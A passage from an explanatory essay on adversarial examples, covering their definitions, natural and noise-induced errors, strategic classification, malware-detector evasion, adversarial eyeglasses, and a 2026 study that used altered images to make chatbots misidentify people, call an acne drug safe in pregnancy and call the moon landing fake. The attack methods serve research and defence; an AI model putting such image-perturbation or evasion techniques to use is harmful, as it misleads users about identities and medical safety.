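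The scores come from the paper's 2021 version and describe the classifiers of that time. By then a vision transformer, a newer type of network, had scored 28.2%. A photograph stays in ImageNet-A even when a better classifier names it correctly, so being in the set does not mean that every classifier gets it wrong.

The researchers who picked these photographs wanted to fool a classifier, but the people who took them did not. Hendrycks and colleagues quote OpenAI's definition and add that people may choose real-world images "adversarially". This stretches the word "designed", but with good reason, because an attacker can gain as much by choosing an input as by altering one. A photograph can therefore be on iNaturalist for years and become an adversarial example when somebody selects it. *Natural Adversarial Objects* (2021) stretches the definition in the same way. It defines adversarial examples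 as inputs specifically designed to cause errors, then collects its own by a similar method, using a program that finds and names the objects in a picture.

### Errors under random noise

Random noise has no purpose at all, and it moves an image much further than an attacker needs to. Ford and colleagues asked whether the errors it causes are nevertheless related to the ones that attackers find. They considered the error set E, which contains every input that the classifier gets wrong, and measured the distance d from an original to the nearest point in it. For a linear classifier this distance follows from the error rate under noise:

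d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each number in the input, μ is the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong, and Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share μ of the area to its left. Suppose noise with σ = 0.1 causes errors on 1% of the copies. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the nearest error is about 0.23 away. A 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 3,072 numbers, so this noise typically moves it by 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.54. The attacker can therefore cause an error with a change more than 20 times smaller. As in the earlier example with 1,000 weights, the random changes mostly cancel each other.

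Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several of them. For most images, the nearest error that an attack could find was about as far away as the formula predicted. In one test, they added noise to a photograph of a panda, and the network labeled it "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of cases. The noisy images were typically at a distance of 31.4 from the original. The formula predicted an error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. The researchers mapped the network's answers on a plane through the original, an error caused by noise, and the attack's error. Both errors lay in one connected region, and the attack's error differed from the rest of that region only in being closer to the original.

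The prediction is rough, and for another image the attack needed a perturbation about twice as large as the formula predicted. A network trained on MNIST to resist small perturbations was a clearer exception, because it became harder to attack but no better at handling noise.

For images that are already noisy, a theorem establishes the connection for every classifier. If the classifier gets a fraction μ of the noisy copies wrong, with μ below one half, at least half of the copies lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. In the example above, half of them would be within 0.23. The theorem does not cover the clean original, where the evidence comes from the tests on particular networks. Both results also depend on the same-class assumption, because Ford and colleagues treat noise as leaving the true class unchanged.

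If they are right, an attacker usually finds errors that exist anyway. The attacker's purpose explains how someone found a particular error, but not why the classifier makes it.

### Two reasons for leaving natural errors out

Meng leaves natural errors out of the definition partly because researchers already call them test errors. This argument, which rests mainly on established usage, would be stronger if natural and deliberate errors had different causes, but the results on noise suggest that they often share one. Separate names are still somewhat useful, because a test error rate measures how often a classifier fails on typical inputs, while a successful attack requires only one failure near a given input.

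Meng's other reason is that natural errors take a lot of work to find, but the work has proved manageable. For the dragonflies, Hendrycks and colleagues used labels that website users had already supplied, and programs narrowed 81,413 photographs to 1,452 before people made the final selection by eye, though the work still took graduate students several months. Besides, how hard an error is to find doesn't determine what kind of error it is.

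Attackers have no reason to care whether a misclassified input was made on purpose. Gilmer and colleagues list MagNet among the defences that make a classifier less accurate on ordinary test inputs, so an attacker who submits such inputs is slightly more likely to succeed against a classifier with MagNet than against one without it. Meng does check accuracy on normal inputs, but the formal definition doesn't count any of these misclassified inputs as adversarial examples.

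### Attempts and successes

Goodfellow's rule that failed attempts count matters when somebody has to choose between two classifiers. If a share p of the inputs will come from attackers, a classifier's expected accuracy is

(1 − p) × accuracy on clean inputs + p × accuracy on adversarial examples

Goodfellow compares an unprotected classifier with one whose training included a defence called ALP. The ALP classifier is more accurate under attack but less accurate on clean photographs, and it comes out ahead only if at least about 7.1% of the inputs are adversarial examples. If only successful attacks counted, both classifiers would score zero in the second term, and the unprotected one would seem better however many attackers there were. (Goodfellow warns that a stronger attack could lower the measured accuracies and move the 7.1%.)

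A definition that counts failed attempts as adversarial examples must require purpose. A failed attempt is an input that the classifier gets right, and it may be identical to a photograph taken with no intent to fool the classifier. A definition that required neither purpose nor an error would cover every input. A definition that requires an error can omit purpose, as those of Evans and of Wang and colleagues do.

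### Wanting another answer and wanting a mistake

A job applicant who has managed people for ten years might learn that the program screening her CV looks for the word "management", and so replace "ran a team of twelve" with "team management". She wants to change the program's answer, and she believes the new answer will be correct. Another applicant, who has never managed anybody, adds the same word. Only the second CV is designed to cause a mistake, although the changed line may be the same in both.

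OpenAI's definition covers the second CV but not the first. Evans's oracle formula can cover the first too, because the program gives the answer the applicant wanted and her qualifications have not changed. Her CV would then be an adversarial example even though rewording it corrected the program's mistake about her. The reworded CV is a workaround, an input altered on purpose so that a model gives the answer its user believes correct. People also use workarounds in medicine. Many applicants want the interview but do not know whether they meet the standard, so their purpose alone does not show whether they are trying to cause a mistake.

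Researchers call the study of this kind of behaviour strategic classification. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) start from the finding that children from homes with many books do better at school. If a school selected students by the number of books at home, parents could fill an attic with unread books. Hardt and colleagues call this gaming and describe it as "not dishonest or against the rules".

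Its model is a game between a Jury, which publishes a classifier f, and a Contestant, who then may change the input x to Δ(x) at a cost c. Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1. The payoffs are

Jury: the probability that f(Δ(x)) = h(x)

Contestant: the average of f(Δ(x)) − c(x, Δ(x))

where h(x) is the true class of the original input. The Contestant gains 2 by turning a rejection into an acceptance, and so changes the input only if this costs less than 2. The Contestant's payoff depends on being accepted and does not depend on whether the acceptance is a mistake. Hardt and colleagues explain that earlier models, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, fit such cases badly, because both sides benefit when a good college admits a good student.

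Suppose that the students who will do well are exactly those whose parents own more than 100 books, that each extra book costs 0.02, and that a family will pay 1.98 for 99 books to get its child admitted, but not 2 for 100. If the school accepts everyone with at least 101 books, any family with two or more will buy the rest. If it requires 200 instead, only families that already own more than 100 will reach the threshold. The school then classifies every student correctly, even though many of the successful families changed their input on purpose. A good classifier in this setting allows for gaming and may even require it of honest applicants.

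One limit of the model is that every answer is judged by the original input. If the applicant responded to the program by taking a management course and becoming qualified, accepting her would still count as an error. The model also fits people who do want mistakes, such as spammers, who gain nothing from a correct answer. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) treats the game as part of a wider theory of predictions that change the data they are about, which can happen even when nobody wants a mistake.

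### Stating the attacker's aims first

Gilmer and colleagues adopt OpenAI's definition and conclude from it that an adversarial example matters because an adversary supplied it, not because the input is special in itself. They argue that researchers who claim to improve security must therefore first state what the attacker wants, knows about the classifier, and can submit as input. The order of moves also matters, since a defender who has already seen the attack can train a classifier on it.

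Well over fifty papers on defences had assumed that the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it only within a small perturbation limit. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real situation in which an attacker's changes must be undetectable and found no compelling one. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get it past a program that recognises copyrighted video, but the viewers will tolerate obvious cropping. A thief with a stolen phone can hold anything in front of its camera. The usual example is a stop sign altered so subtly that only a car's classifier misreads it, but an attacker who wants cars to crash could more easily knock the sign over or put a bag over it.

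Goodfellow, a co-author, added two objections. He argued that research on small perturbations can reveal basic facts about neural networks, which may later help security. He also disagreed with his co-authors' view that a classifier that errs on more of the possible inputs should be easier to attack. He thought it matters more for security whether an attacker can find the errors easily, repeat them and use them against other models. The images produced by the fast gradient sign method are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible images, yet most undefended classifiers fail on them. In a lecture, Goodfellow called the game with a perturbation limit "the drosophila of adversarial machine learning", after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is convenient. He thought the game was clear and difficult enough for basic research, but irrelevant to most practical problems.

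Gilmer and colleagues accept research on small perturbations if researchers do not present it as security work, but they are less confident that its results carry over to other attacks. They tested an MNIST classifier that had withstood every published attack within its perturbation limit, this time allowing unlimited changes to the background of each digit. The digits remained readable, but the classifier failed on all of them. Hendrycks and colleagues report that training against small perturbations lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 2.17% to 1.68%. Ford and colleagues found that such training improved a classifier's accuracy on images with noise and blur, but lowered it from 85% to 55% on images with severely altered contrast. So far, research on small perturbations has taught researchers something about random noise and much less about inputs that an attacker is free to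 choose.

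## Deliberately engineered false positives and false negatives

A stop sign that a car's classifier reads as a yield sign is a false negative for the class "stop" and a false positive for "yield". It is not an error for "speed limit", because the classifier correctly reported no speed limit sign. Using the two terms therefore requires naming a class of interest. For road signs, "stop" is the obvious choice, because a car that misses a stop sign may drive into a junction without stopping. The terms also require an agreed true class, so nobody can apply them to a diagnosis while doctors still disagree about it.

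In an untargeted attack on the stop sign, the attacker engineers a false negative for "stop" but doesn't choose which class gets the false positive. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses that class too. Goodfellow gives the example of someone who wants to get into a secure facility by fooling its face-recognition system. If the system mistakes him for a stranger, the door stays shut, so he needs it to mistake him for someone with access. A fugitive walking past a camera has an easier task, because any answer other than his own name is enough.

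Every targeted success is also an untargeted success, so an attack's targeted success rate can't exceed its untargeted success rate. With only two classes, such as "malicious" and "benign", the rates are equal because each input has only one possible wrong answer.

### What the attacker gains from each error

*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) connects the two errors with two older goals of computer security. The integrity goal is to keep attackers away from what the system protects, and the availability goal is to keep the system usable for everyone else. A virus author wants a virus to pass the filter, which is a false negative and violates integrity. An unscrupulous merchant might want a security system to block a competitor's customers as intruders. Those false positives violate availability. Someone who tampers with a medical scan could want the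 system either to report a tumour that isn't there or to miss a real one.

False negatives correspond to integrity violations only if the harmful class is the positive one, as Barreno and colleagues stipulate. At the door of the secure facility, the positive class is more naturally "people with access", so an intruder whom the system accepts is a false positive, even though he has violated its integrity. Barreno and colleagues also limit their analysis to two classes and say that extending it to more is not straightforward.

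They use the word "targeted" in another sense, for an attack that succeeds only if the classifier gets one particular input wrong. A spammer with a single message to deliver is making a targeted attack, while one who can choose among many versions of it is making an "indiscriminate" one. The distinction affects how much protection a low error rate gives, and it is separate from whether the attacker chooses which wrong class the classifier outputs.

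### Why a low error rate does not stop an attacker

Suppose a detector is wrong on 1% of the inputs that come from its usual source. An attacker who draws inputs from the same source and tries them one by one will find at least one error in n attempts with probability

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If a detector has a 1% error rate, an attacker making independent attempts has a 63% chance of finding an input it gets wrong within 100 attempts and a 95% chance within 300. The attacker then sends that input repeatedly. If the detector always gives the same answer to the same input, its error rate on these repeated inputs is 100%. Lowering the ordinary error rate to 0.01% would raise the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance to about 30,000, but a program can make these unobserved if the attacker has a copy of the detector.

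The attacker must be able to use the input that the model misclassifies. A spammer may not care which of a thousand messages gets through, as long as it advertises the product, but an intruder gains nothing from learning that the camera at the door misreads somebody else's face. Resubmission therefore helps what Barreno and colleagues call an indiscriminate attacker far more than one who needs a particular input to be misclassified.

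The defender can also block an input after noticing it. This is less effective when the attacker has many other failing inputs ready, but collecting them by trying ordinary inputs at random is slow. Attackers who deliberately alter inputs can find errors that ordinary inputs would hardly ever cause, and that therefore add almost nothing to the measured error rate.

### Malicious files that pass as harmless

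Malware detectors allow a clean test of this, because running a file can show whether it is still harmful. *Automatically Evading Classifiers* (Xu, Qi and Evans, 2016) reports the full results of the PDF experiment that Evans later used to illustrate his oracle definition. Xu, Qi and Evans attacked two detectors, PDFrate and Hidost, which both judge a file by its structure without running it. Hidost's makers designed it to resist evasion. In their own tests, it missed 28 of 5,000 malicious files (0.56%), and 30 under what they called the "strongest conceivable mimicry attack", in which malicious files imitate harmless ones.

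Xu and colleagues started with 500 malicious files that PDFrate and Hidost both recognised. For each file, they produced a version that PDFrate passed as benign and a version that Hidost passed. They ran the altered files to confirm that they were still harmful, so identifying the errors does not depend on anyone's judgement or on a label copied from the original.

The check was not perfectly reliable. When the researchers ran each unaltered file ten times, the file showed its characteristic behaviour in 95% of runs on average, and in only half in the worst case. If an altered file is still harmful but happens not to show that behaviour during the check, the researchers discard a version that works. Such errors make an attack look harder than it is, so they cannot explain the perfect score.

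The attack on PDFrate took about a week on one desktop computer and produced 16,985 evasive files, about 34 for each original. PDFrate scored one original at 0.998 on a scale where 1 is the most malicious. Just adding some pages to the document lowered the score to 0.43, below the usual threshold of 0.5. Xu and colleagues concluded that both detectors relied on superficial properties that distinguish malicious from harmless files in the training data but that an attacker can change without affecting the harm the file does.

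Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would catch that file but produce more false positives. The attacker could then continue the search to find a file that scores below 0.4. Evans later showed evasive files that the same method had found with PDFrate's threshold set at 0.25.

The researchers chose the 500 files from an archive of 10,980. They excluded most of the others because those files showed no network activity on the test machine, so the researchers could not have verified that altered versions were still harmful. That left 1,384 usable files. PDFrate recognised 1,378 of these as harmful, but Hidost recognised only 502. The researchers also excluded files that a detector already missed, because they could not use them to show that an attack works.

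Hidost had thus missed 64% of the usable files before anyone tried to fool it, more than a hundred times the rate in its developers' tests. Some of these misses may be a side effect of the experiment, because the researchers had first run every file through software that rewrites its structure. Either way, the error rate measured on files from one source was a poor predictor of the rate on files from another.

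The perfect score may not extend to all malware either, because each of the 500 files exploits one of only two flaws in an old version of Adobe Reader.

### Avoiding recognition and passing for someone else

An attacker can exploit both false positives and false negatives in face recognition. In *Accessorize to a crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) printed eyeglass frames with patterns that let the wearer either escape recognition or pass for another person. They worked mainly with systems whose inner workings they knew. Most research on altered photographs lets the attacker edit the image itself, but their attackers could change only physical objects that appeared in it, as the same group explained in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018).

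The best-known result is a false positive for the actress Milla Jovovich. A face-recognition system identified a white man wearing the glasses as her with 87.87% accuracy, which presumably means in that share of the pictures (Boing Boing, 2016). Motherboard reported that he was one of the researchers and that the glasses had a 90% success rate against Face++, an existing face-recognition program. Nobody looking at him would have mistaken him for Jovovich, so his true class was clear.

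The group later designed glasses that looked more ordinary and worked for several wearers. Eye on A.I.'s *Is That Guacamole Actually My Mother?* reports that the new glasses were good at preventing recognition but worse than the earlier ones at impersonation. This is to be expected, because impersonation requires a particular wrong answer.

Some people want a false negative to protect their privacy. Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026) studied disguises as a way of doing this in public places. A person who wears one is attacking the system in the technical sense, not using a workaround, because she would be happy for the system to give her the wrong name. Petrelli and colleagues found that attacks on digital images work well but do not capture the complexity of a live recognition system, in which the attacker controls neither the camera nor the light. Success rates for altered image files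 are therefore weak evidence of what someone can achieve by dressing differently.

### Images that belong to no class

A stop sign classified as a yield sign is a false negative for "stop sign" and a false positive for "yield sign", but a false positive can also occur without a false negative. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, produced many such cases by starting with images of random noise and adjusting them until a network assigned them to a chosen class, such as "cat", with more than 90% confidence. For ordinary networks, the resulting images still look like noise to a person. They are false positives for "cat", but they are not false negatives for anything, because noise belongs to none of the network's ten classes. Although the network has to assign even noise to some class, it could do so with low confidence.

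Salvatore and colleagues repeated this with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image fits a piece of text. Photographs typically score about 0.3 against a vague description such as "an image of a cat", and plain noise scores about 0.25. The researchers made images that scored at least 0.6, twice the score of a typical real match, against descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom". These images also looked like noise. The method worked equally well when they replaced the description with a string of random letters. Random letters don't describe any picture, so every image that CLIP matched to them was a false positive.

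Image-matching systems are open to another kind of engineered false positive. They find copies of known pictures, such as banned ones, by reducing each picture to a short code and comparing codes. This method, called perceptual hashing, is meant to give a resized or slightly edited copy nearly the same code as the original. A collision occurs when two unrelated pictures have matching codes. An attacker who could produce collisions at will could get innocent pictures reported as banned, which is an availability attack. The corresponding integrity attack would be to alter a banned picture until its code no longer matches.

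Collisions must exist because there are far more possible pictures than short codes. Whether they matter depends on how easily someone can construct one. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, a 2026 study of attacks on chatbots, mentions perceptual hashing among the systems that researchers have attacked in demonstrations. The true class is unusually clear in these cases, because whether one picture is a copy of another depends on how it was made.

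### How widely a network's accepted images spread

Salvatore and colleagues used their noise images to propose an explanation for adversarial examples in general. For a class c, they consider every image that the network confidently assigns to it:

{ x in [0, 1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

Here x is an image made of D numbers between 0 and 1, and p(c | x) is the network's confidence in class c. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class. Most of their tests used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of colour photographs in ten classes, where D is 3,072.

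They then measured how many directions the set extends in. One of their two measures is the participation ratio. It starts from a sample of images and finds D perpendicular directions along which the images vary independently of each other. If λ₁ to λ_D are the variances along these directions, the participation ratio is

(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

With three directions and equal variances, this is 9/3 = 3. If the variances are 10, 1 and 1, it is 144/102, or about 1.4, because most of the variation is along one direction.

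The other measure compares each image's distance to its nearest neighbour in the sample with its distance to the second nearest. In a set with d dimensions, the second-nearest neighbour is more than twice as far away as the nearest with probability 2⁻ᵈ. That is half the time for points along a line, and about once in a thousand for d = 10. The distribution of these ratios therefore gives an estimate of d. When d is large, the estimate is too low unless the sample is enormous, so Salvatore and colleagues treat it as a lower bound.

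| | Images the network accepts | Photographs of the class |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Nearest-neighbour estimate | at least 500 | about 20 |

These figures are for a network that classified 94.78% of ordinary test photographs correctly, but none correctly when strong attacks could change every number in the image by up to 8/255 (a robust accuracy of 0%). The pattern was the same for a network trained on the larger images of ImageNet, where the participation ratio was over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs.

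The proposed explanation is that a set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to almost any image. A photograph of a dog would then be close to an image that the network calls a cat. If this is right, more robust networks should have lower values on both measures. Salvatore and colleagues found that pattern in 18 networks, though the most robust still had a participation ratio of about 250, far above 10. In a network with a robust accuracy of 71%, some of the images made from noise were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer, and these came from the classes with the lowest participation ratios.

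The measurements support a connection, but several steps between that connection and the explanation are uncertain. Both measures describe how a sample is spread, not how much of image space the set fills. A tiny ball extends equally in all 3,072 directions, so its participation ratio is 3,072, even though it contains almost none of the possible images. Salvatore and colleagues write that a network's set for one class "fills up nearly all of image space". That cannot be literally true of all ten classes, because a network cannot be more than 90% confident in two classes at once.

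The sampling method may also account for part of the result. Random noise varies about equally in every direction. Each sample started as noise and stopped changing as soon as the network's confidence passed 90%, so samples that had only a short way to go would still be spread much like the noise. A short distance to the set would then produce a high participation ratio, whereas the theory requires the spread to determine the distance. Salvatore and colleagues found that distances measured from photographs closely follow those measured from noise, but this does not rule out an effect of distance on spread.

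They derived the effect of dimension on distance only for a simplified case, in which the set is an ellipsoid with d dimensions. The average squared distance from a random image to it is roughly

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the typical radius of the ellipsoid. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6, and the first term adds this up over the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. As d rises from a few dimensions to all 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 to about 50. The direction of the effect is as predicted, but 50 is still too far. A change of 8/255 to every number has a squared length of only about 3, so on these figures an attacker within the usual limit would not reach a typical ellipsoid.

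The comparison with people uses photographs from the dataset. People would also recognise a cat in a drawing, a negative or a very noisy picture, and including those would make the sample more widely spread. This seems unlikely to close a gap between 10 and 3,060, but the size of the gap depends on which pictures are included. A correlation among the 18 networks also cannot show whether a narrower set makes a network robust or whether training for robustness produces both.

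### Vision-language models in 2026

Many people now ask questions about pictures using vision-language models, which take an image and text as input and answer in text. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, tested models in public use early that year, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2. They had no access to these models' inner workings, so they used a method about ten years old to alter images to mislead freely available models, and relied on the same changes to mislead the tested models.

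In one experiment, they took photographs of ten public figures and altered each one nine times, so that a model would take the person for each of the other nine. This gave 90 images. Four models then had to name the person shown:

| Model | Did not name the right person | Named the person the attacker chose |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 95.6% | 54.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.6% | 35.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 87.8% | 48.9% |
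| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.4% | 22.2% |

The middle column counts false negatives for the real person, and the last counts false positives for the chosen person. As with the glasses, hiding an identity was much easier than replacing it. The middle column may somewhat overstate the attack's success, because it includes any portrait that a model would not have identified correctly even without the attack. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are missing from the table because they decline to identify people in photographs, which prevents both kinds of error but also any correct identification.

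Whether a false positive or a false negative does harm depends on the question. Zhang and colleagues altered a picture of Roaccutane, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, to make models mistake it for a supplement for pregnant women. Five of the six models tested called it safe in pregnancy every time, a false negative for the class "dangerous in pregnancy". The sixth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, recognised the drug and gave a warning. The researchers also got Grok 4.2 to produce a false positive by warning of severe harm from Tylenol, a common painkiller that doctors consider safe in pregnancy.

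Both attacks on medicines needed a perturbation limit of 32/255, four times the usual one, apparently because the models could read the name on the box. Written words protected the models in other cases too. When the researchers altered only the photograph in an image of a news article, they fooled none of the models. Even at the usual limit, the changes can be visible in a large image. A long answer can also reveal the attack, as when Grok's warning about Tylenol went on to mention Roaccutane.

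Zhang and colleagues chose the pictures by hand, so their success rates do not describe arbitrary images. They still regard the rates as lower bounds, because an attacker can try several versions in private and publish only one that works. They add that a defence that stopped 95% of attempts would have the same weakness. If attempts succeeded independently, 60 of them would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. Real attempts are probably not independent, since the models confused some pairs of people much more readily than others.

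In another experiment, the researchers altered eight photographs of well-documented events, including the first moon landing and the attacks of September 11, so that models would associate them with the words "fake news". They asked six models about each picture five times and counted how often each model called the event fake. The rates ranged from 37.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview, and four of the six models called the events fake more than half the time. ChatGPT called the moon landing fake and gave as its reason that the image appeared to be altered. The image had been altered, but the answer was wrong because the landing did happen.

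## Distance from an original, and three formal definitions of error

In Goodfellow's account, researchers limit perturbations so that they can reuse the original input's label, since most possible inputs have no label. MNIST, for example, has labels for 70,000 images, but its format of 784 pixels with 256 possible shades each allows about 10¹⁸⁸⁸.

### Carrying a label to nearby images

If an image is labeled "4" in the dataset, every image within a distance ε of it also counts as a 4, so a program can score the classifier on any of them without a person labeling it. Goodfellow would test classifiers on every possible input if they could all be labeled. He treats ε as the distance from the original image within which its label can be trusted.

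Carrying labels requires a measure of distance. Four are common:

- L0 is the number of pixels that changed.
- L1 is the sum of the sizes of the changes.
- L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel.

Suppose an image has 100 pixels, each with a value between 0 and 1. One person darkens a single pixel by 0.6, and another darkens every pixel by 0.05:

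| Change | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel by 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| All 100 pixels by 0.05 | 100 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The single dot is the smaller change under L0 and L1, while the faint overall darkening is smaller under L2 and L∞. Wang and colleagues compared seven early studies and found all four measures in use. The fast gradient sign method fits L∞, since it changes every pixel by the same ε. An attack by Papernot and colleagues keeps L0 low by changing only the pixels that do most to raise the score of the class the attacker wants.

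Goodfellow compared the measures on MNIST. He looked for images from different classes that were close together, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. He also added random noise to an image of a 4 without changing its class. A good measure should put the noisy 4 nearer to its original than any image of another digit is.

| Pair of images | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
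| A 3 and a 7, closest in L0 | 63 | 35.0 | 4.86 | 1.0 |
| A 7 and a 9, closest in L1 | 91 | 19.9 | 3.21 | 0.996 |
| A 4 and a 9, closest in L2 | 110 | 21.7 | 2.83 | 1.0 |
| A 4 and a 9, closest in L∞ | 121 | 34.0 | 3.82 | 0.76 |
| A 4 and the same 4 with noise | 784 | 116.0 | 4.8 | 0.3 |

An L2 limit of 4.8 would allow the noise, but it would also let an attacker turn a 4 into a 9, which takes an L2 change of only 2.83. L0 and L1 have the same problem. An L∞ limit of 0.3 allows the noise and rules out all four pairs. Turning a 4 into a 9 means drawing a line across the top, which changes a few pixels a lot, and an L∞ limit restricts how much each pixel can change. Goodfellow's warning is mostly about L2, because L0 and L1 can do better with other kinds of change. For malware, he would drop these distances and consider changes to a program's code that preserve what it does.

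The table also puts an upper limit on ε. If a 4 and a 9 differ by at most 0.76 in every pixel, the image halfway between them is within 0.38 of both. With ε at 0.38 or more, that image would get both labels, and any answer to it would count as an error. An ε of 0.3, which researchers often use for MNIST, avoids this contradiction. Some images within 0.3 of an original may still have changed class, which has to be tested by experiment.

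### Three things to compare the answer with

If a perturbation within the limit can change the true class, it matters what exactly counts as an error. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three formal definitions in use. Each starts from an original x and an altered input x′ within the limit. If h is the classifier and c gives the true class, the definitions differ in what they compare h(x′) with:

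- **Prediction change:** h(x′) ≠ h(x). The answer differs from the classifier's answer for the original.
- **Corrupted instance:** h(x′) ≠ c(x). The answer differs from the original's true class.
- **Error region:** h(x′) ≠ c(x′). The answer differs from the altered input's own true class.

An invented example with a single number as input shows how much the definitions can differ. The inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the true class is "positive" above 0 and "negative" below it. The classifier has learned a boundary of 0.1, so it wrongly calls everything between 0 and 0.1 negative. That interval is 0.1 of a total length of 2, so the ordinary error rate is 5%. An attacker may move each input by up to 0.05.

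Under the prediction-change definition, the attacker has to move the input across the learned boundary. This is possible for originals between 0.05 and 0.15, which make up 5% of all inputs.

Under the corrupted-instance definition, a positive original counts if the attacker can get the classifier to answer "negative" for it. The attacker can do this for every original between 0 and 0.15, including those the classifier already gets wrong. A negative original would have to move past 0.1, which is too far. The total is 7.5%.

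The error-region definition requires the classifier to get the altered input wrong, so that input has to end up between 0 and 0.1. The attacker can move an input there from anywhere between −0.05 and 0.15, a range that contains 10% of inputs.

Suppose further training then moves the learned boundary to exactly 0, so that the classifier is right about every input:

| | Learned boundary 0.1 | Learned boundary 0 |
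|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | 5% | 0% |
| Prediction change | 5% | 5% |
| Corrupted instance | 7.5% | 5% |
| Error region | 10% | 0% |

A perfect classifier has adversarial examples under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. If the attacker moves an input from 0.02 to −0.02, its true class changes from positive to negative, and the classifier correctly changes its answer. Both definitions count this as a successful attack.

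The prediction-change figure is 5% in both columns because it does not depend on the correct answers. It would still be 5% if the learned boundary were at 0.9. Even a useless classifier that gave the same answer to every input would score 0%.

Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition wherever the altered input is supposed to be misclassified. They also note that the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions are equivalent if the same-class assumption, c(x) = c(x′), holds. The prediction-change definition is equivalent to them only if the classifier is also right about the original. In the example, the same-class assumption fails only for originals within 0.05 of zero.

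The corrupted-instance definition is better for some tasks. If rain smudges a handwritten postcode, the post office wants to know which digit the sender wrote, even if the smudged 4 now looks like a 9. The right answer to the altered input is then the original's class, 4.

For photographs, the main advantage of the other two definitions is practical. A researcher always has h(x) and usually has a label for x, but nobody has recorded c(x′). Diochnos and colleagues accept that a researcher may have to use one of the other definitions to estimate the error-region figure, but they want to keep the definition of that figure separate from the method of estimating it.

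A stricter definition, by Suggala and colleagues, requires h(x′) to differ from both c(x) and c(x′). In the example, this gives 7.5% for the flawed classifier and 0% for the perfect one. Suggala and colleagues also subtract the ordinary error rate, which leaves 2.5%, the share of inputs that the classifier originally gets right but that an attacker can make it get wrong without changing their true class.

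### How far the three definitions diverge

The figures differ by a few percentage points on the number line. Diochnos and colleagues found much larger differences for simple rules that answer "yes" if certain bits in a string of 0s and 1s are all 1.

Suppose the true rule requires 4 particular bits to be 1, and the classifier has learned a rule that requires those 4 and 36 others. In a random string, about 20 of these 40 bits are 0, and an attacker has to change all of them to get a "yes" from the classifier. The classifier therefore seems robust under the prediction-change definition. It seems nearly as robust under the corrupted-instance definition, because the true class of most random strings is "no" and the attacker again needs a "yes".

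Under the error-region definition, by contrast, about two changes are enough to produce an error. About 2 of the 4 bits in the true rule are 0, and setting them to 1 changes the true class to "yes". The classifier still answers "no", because many of its other 36 bits are 0.

Diochnos and colleagues proved that under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, the number of changes an attacker needs grows with the length of the learned rule. Under the error-region definition, it grows with the length of the learned rule or the true rule, whichever is shorter. In their experiments with two learning algorithms, the average number of changes was about half that length in each case.

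They then used the error-region definition to ask how robust any classifier could be. If the inputs are random strings of n bits and the classifier gets about 1% of them wrong, changing about 1.17√n bits is enough to make it wrong on half of all strings. For strings of 10,000 bits, that is about 117 changes. Changing twice as many bits raises the error rate to 99%.

The proof relies on the fact that the 1% of strings that cause errors have the fewest other strings near them if they form a ball, meaning all the strings within some number of changes of a central one. Let the centre be the string of all 0s. A random string has n/2 ones on average, with a standard deviation of √n/2. The ball contains the 1% of strings with the fewest ones, so its edge is 2.33 standard deviations, or about 1.16√n ones, below the average. Half of all strings have the average number of ones or fewer, and an attacker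 can move any of them into the ball by changing at most that many 1s to 0s. If the errors are arranged in any other way, the attacker still needs no more changes than this for half of all strings.

The result uses the error-region definition, so it cannot come from counting correct answers as errors. But it depends on every string being equally likely. One of the paper's referees pointed out that for images this would mean completely random pixels. Diochnos and colleagues say that such results do not cover the distributions that produce images or voices.

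In the reviews of *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) published by NIPS, a large machine-learning conference, the same referee raised two objections to the error-region definition. One was that it differs from earlier definitions only where a small change can alter the correct class, while research on adversarial examples usually concentrates on changes that can't. This objection is fair for imperceptible changes to photographs, but less convincing for the larger limits that Goodfellow prefers.

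The other objection concerns inputs that have no certain label. Suppose 70% of people read a smudged digit as a 4 and 30% read it as a 9. The best possible classifier answers "4" and disagrees with 30% of the labels. If c gives the more common reading, the classifier's error-region risk is zero, so its error rate seems to fall when an attacker is present. This happens because the first rate is measured against people's labels and the second against c. Measuring both against c removes the paradox, but somebody then has to decide that the smudged digit is really a 4.

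### Requiring the original label to stay the most probable one

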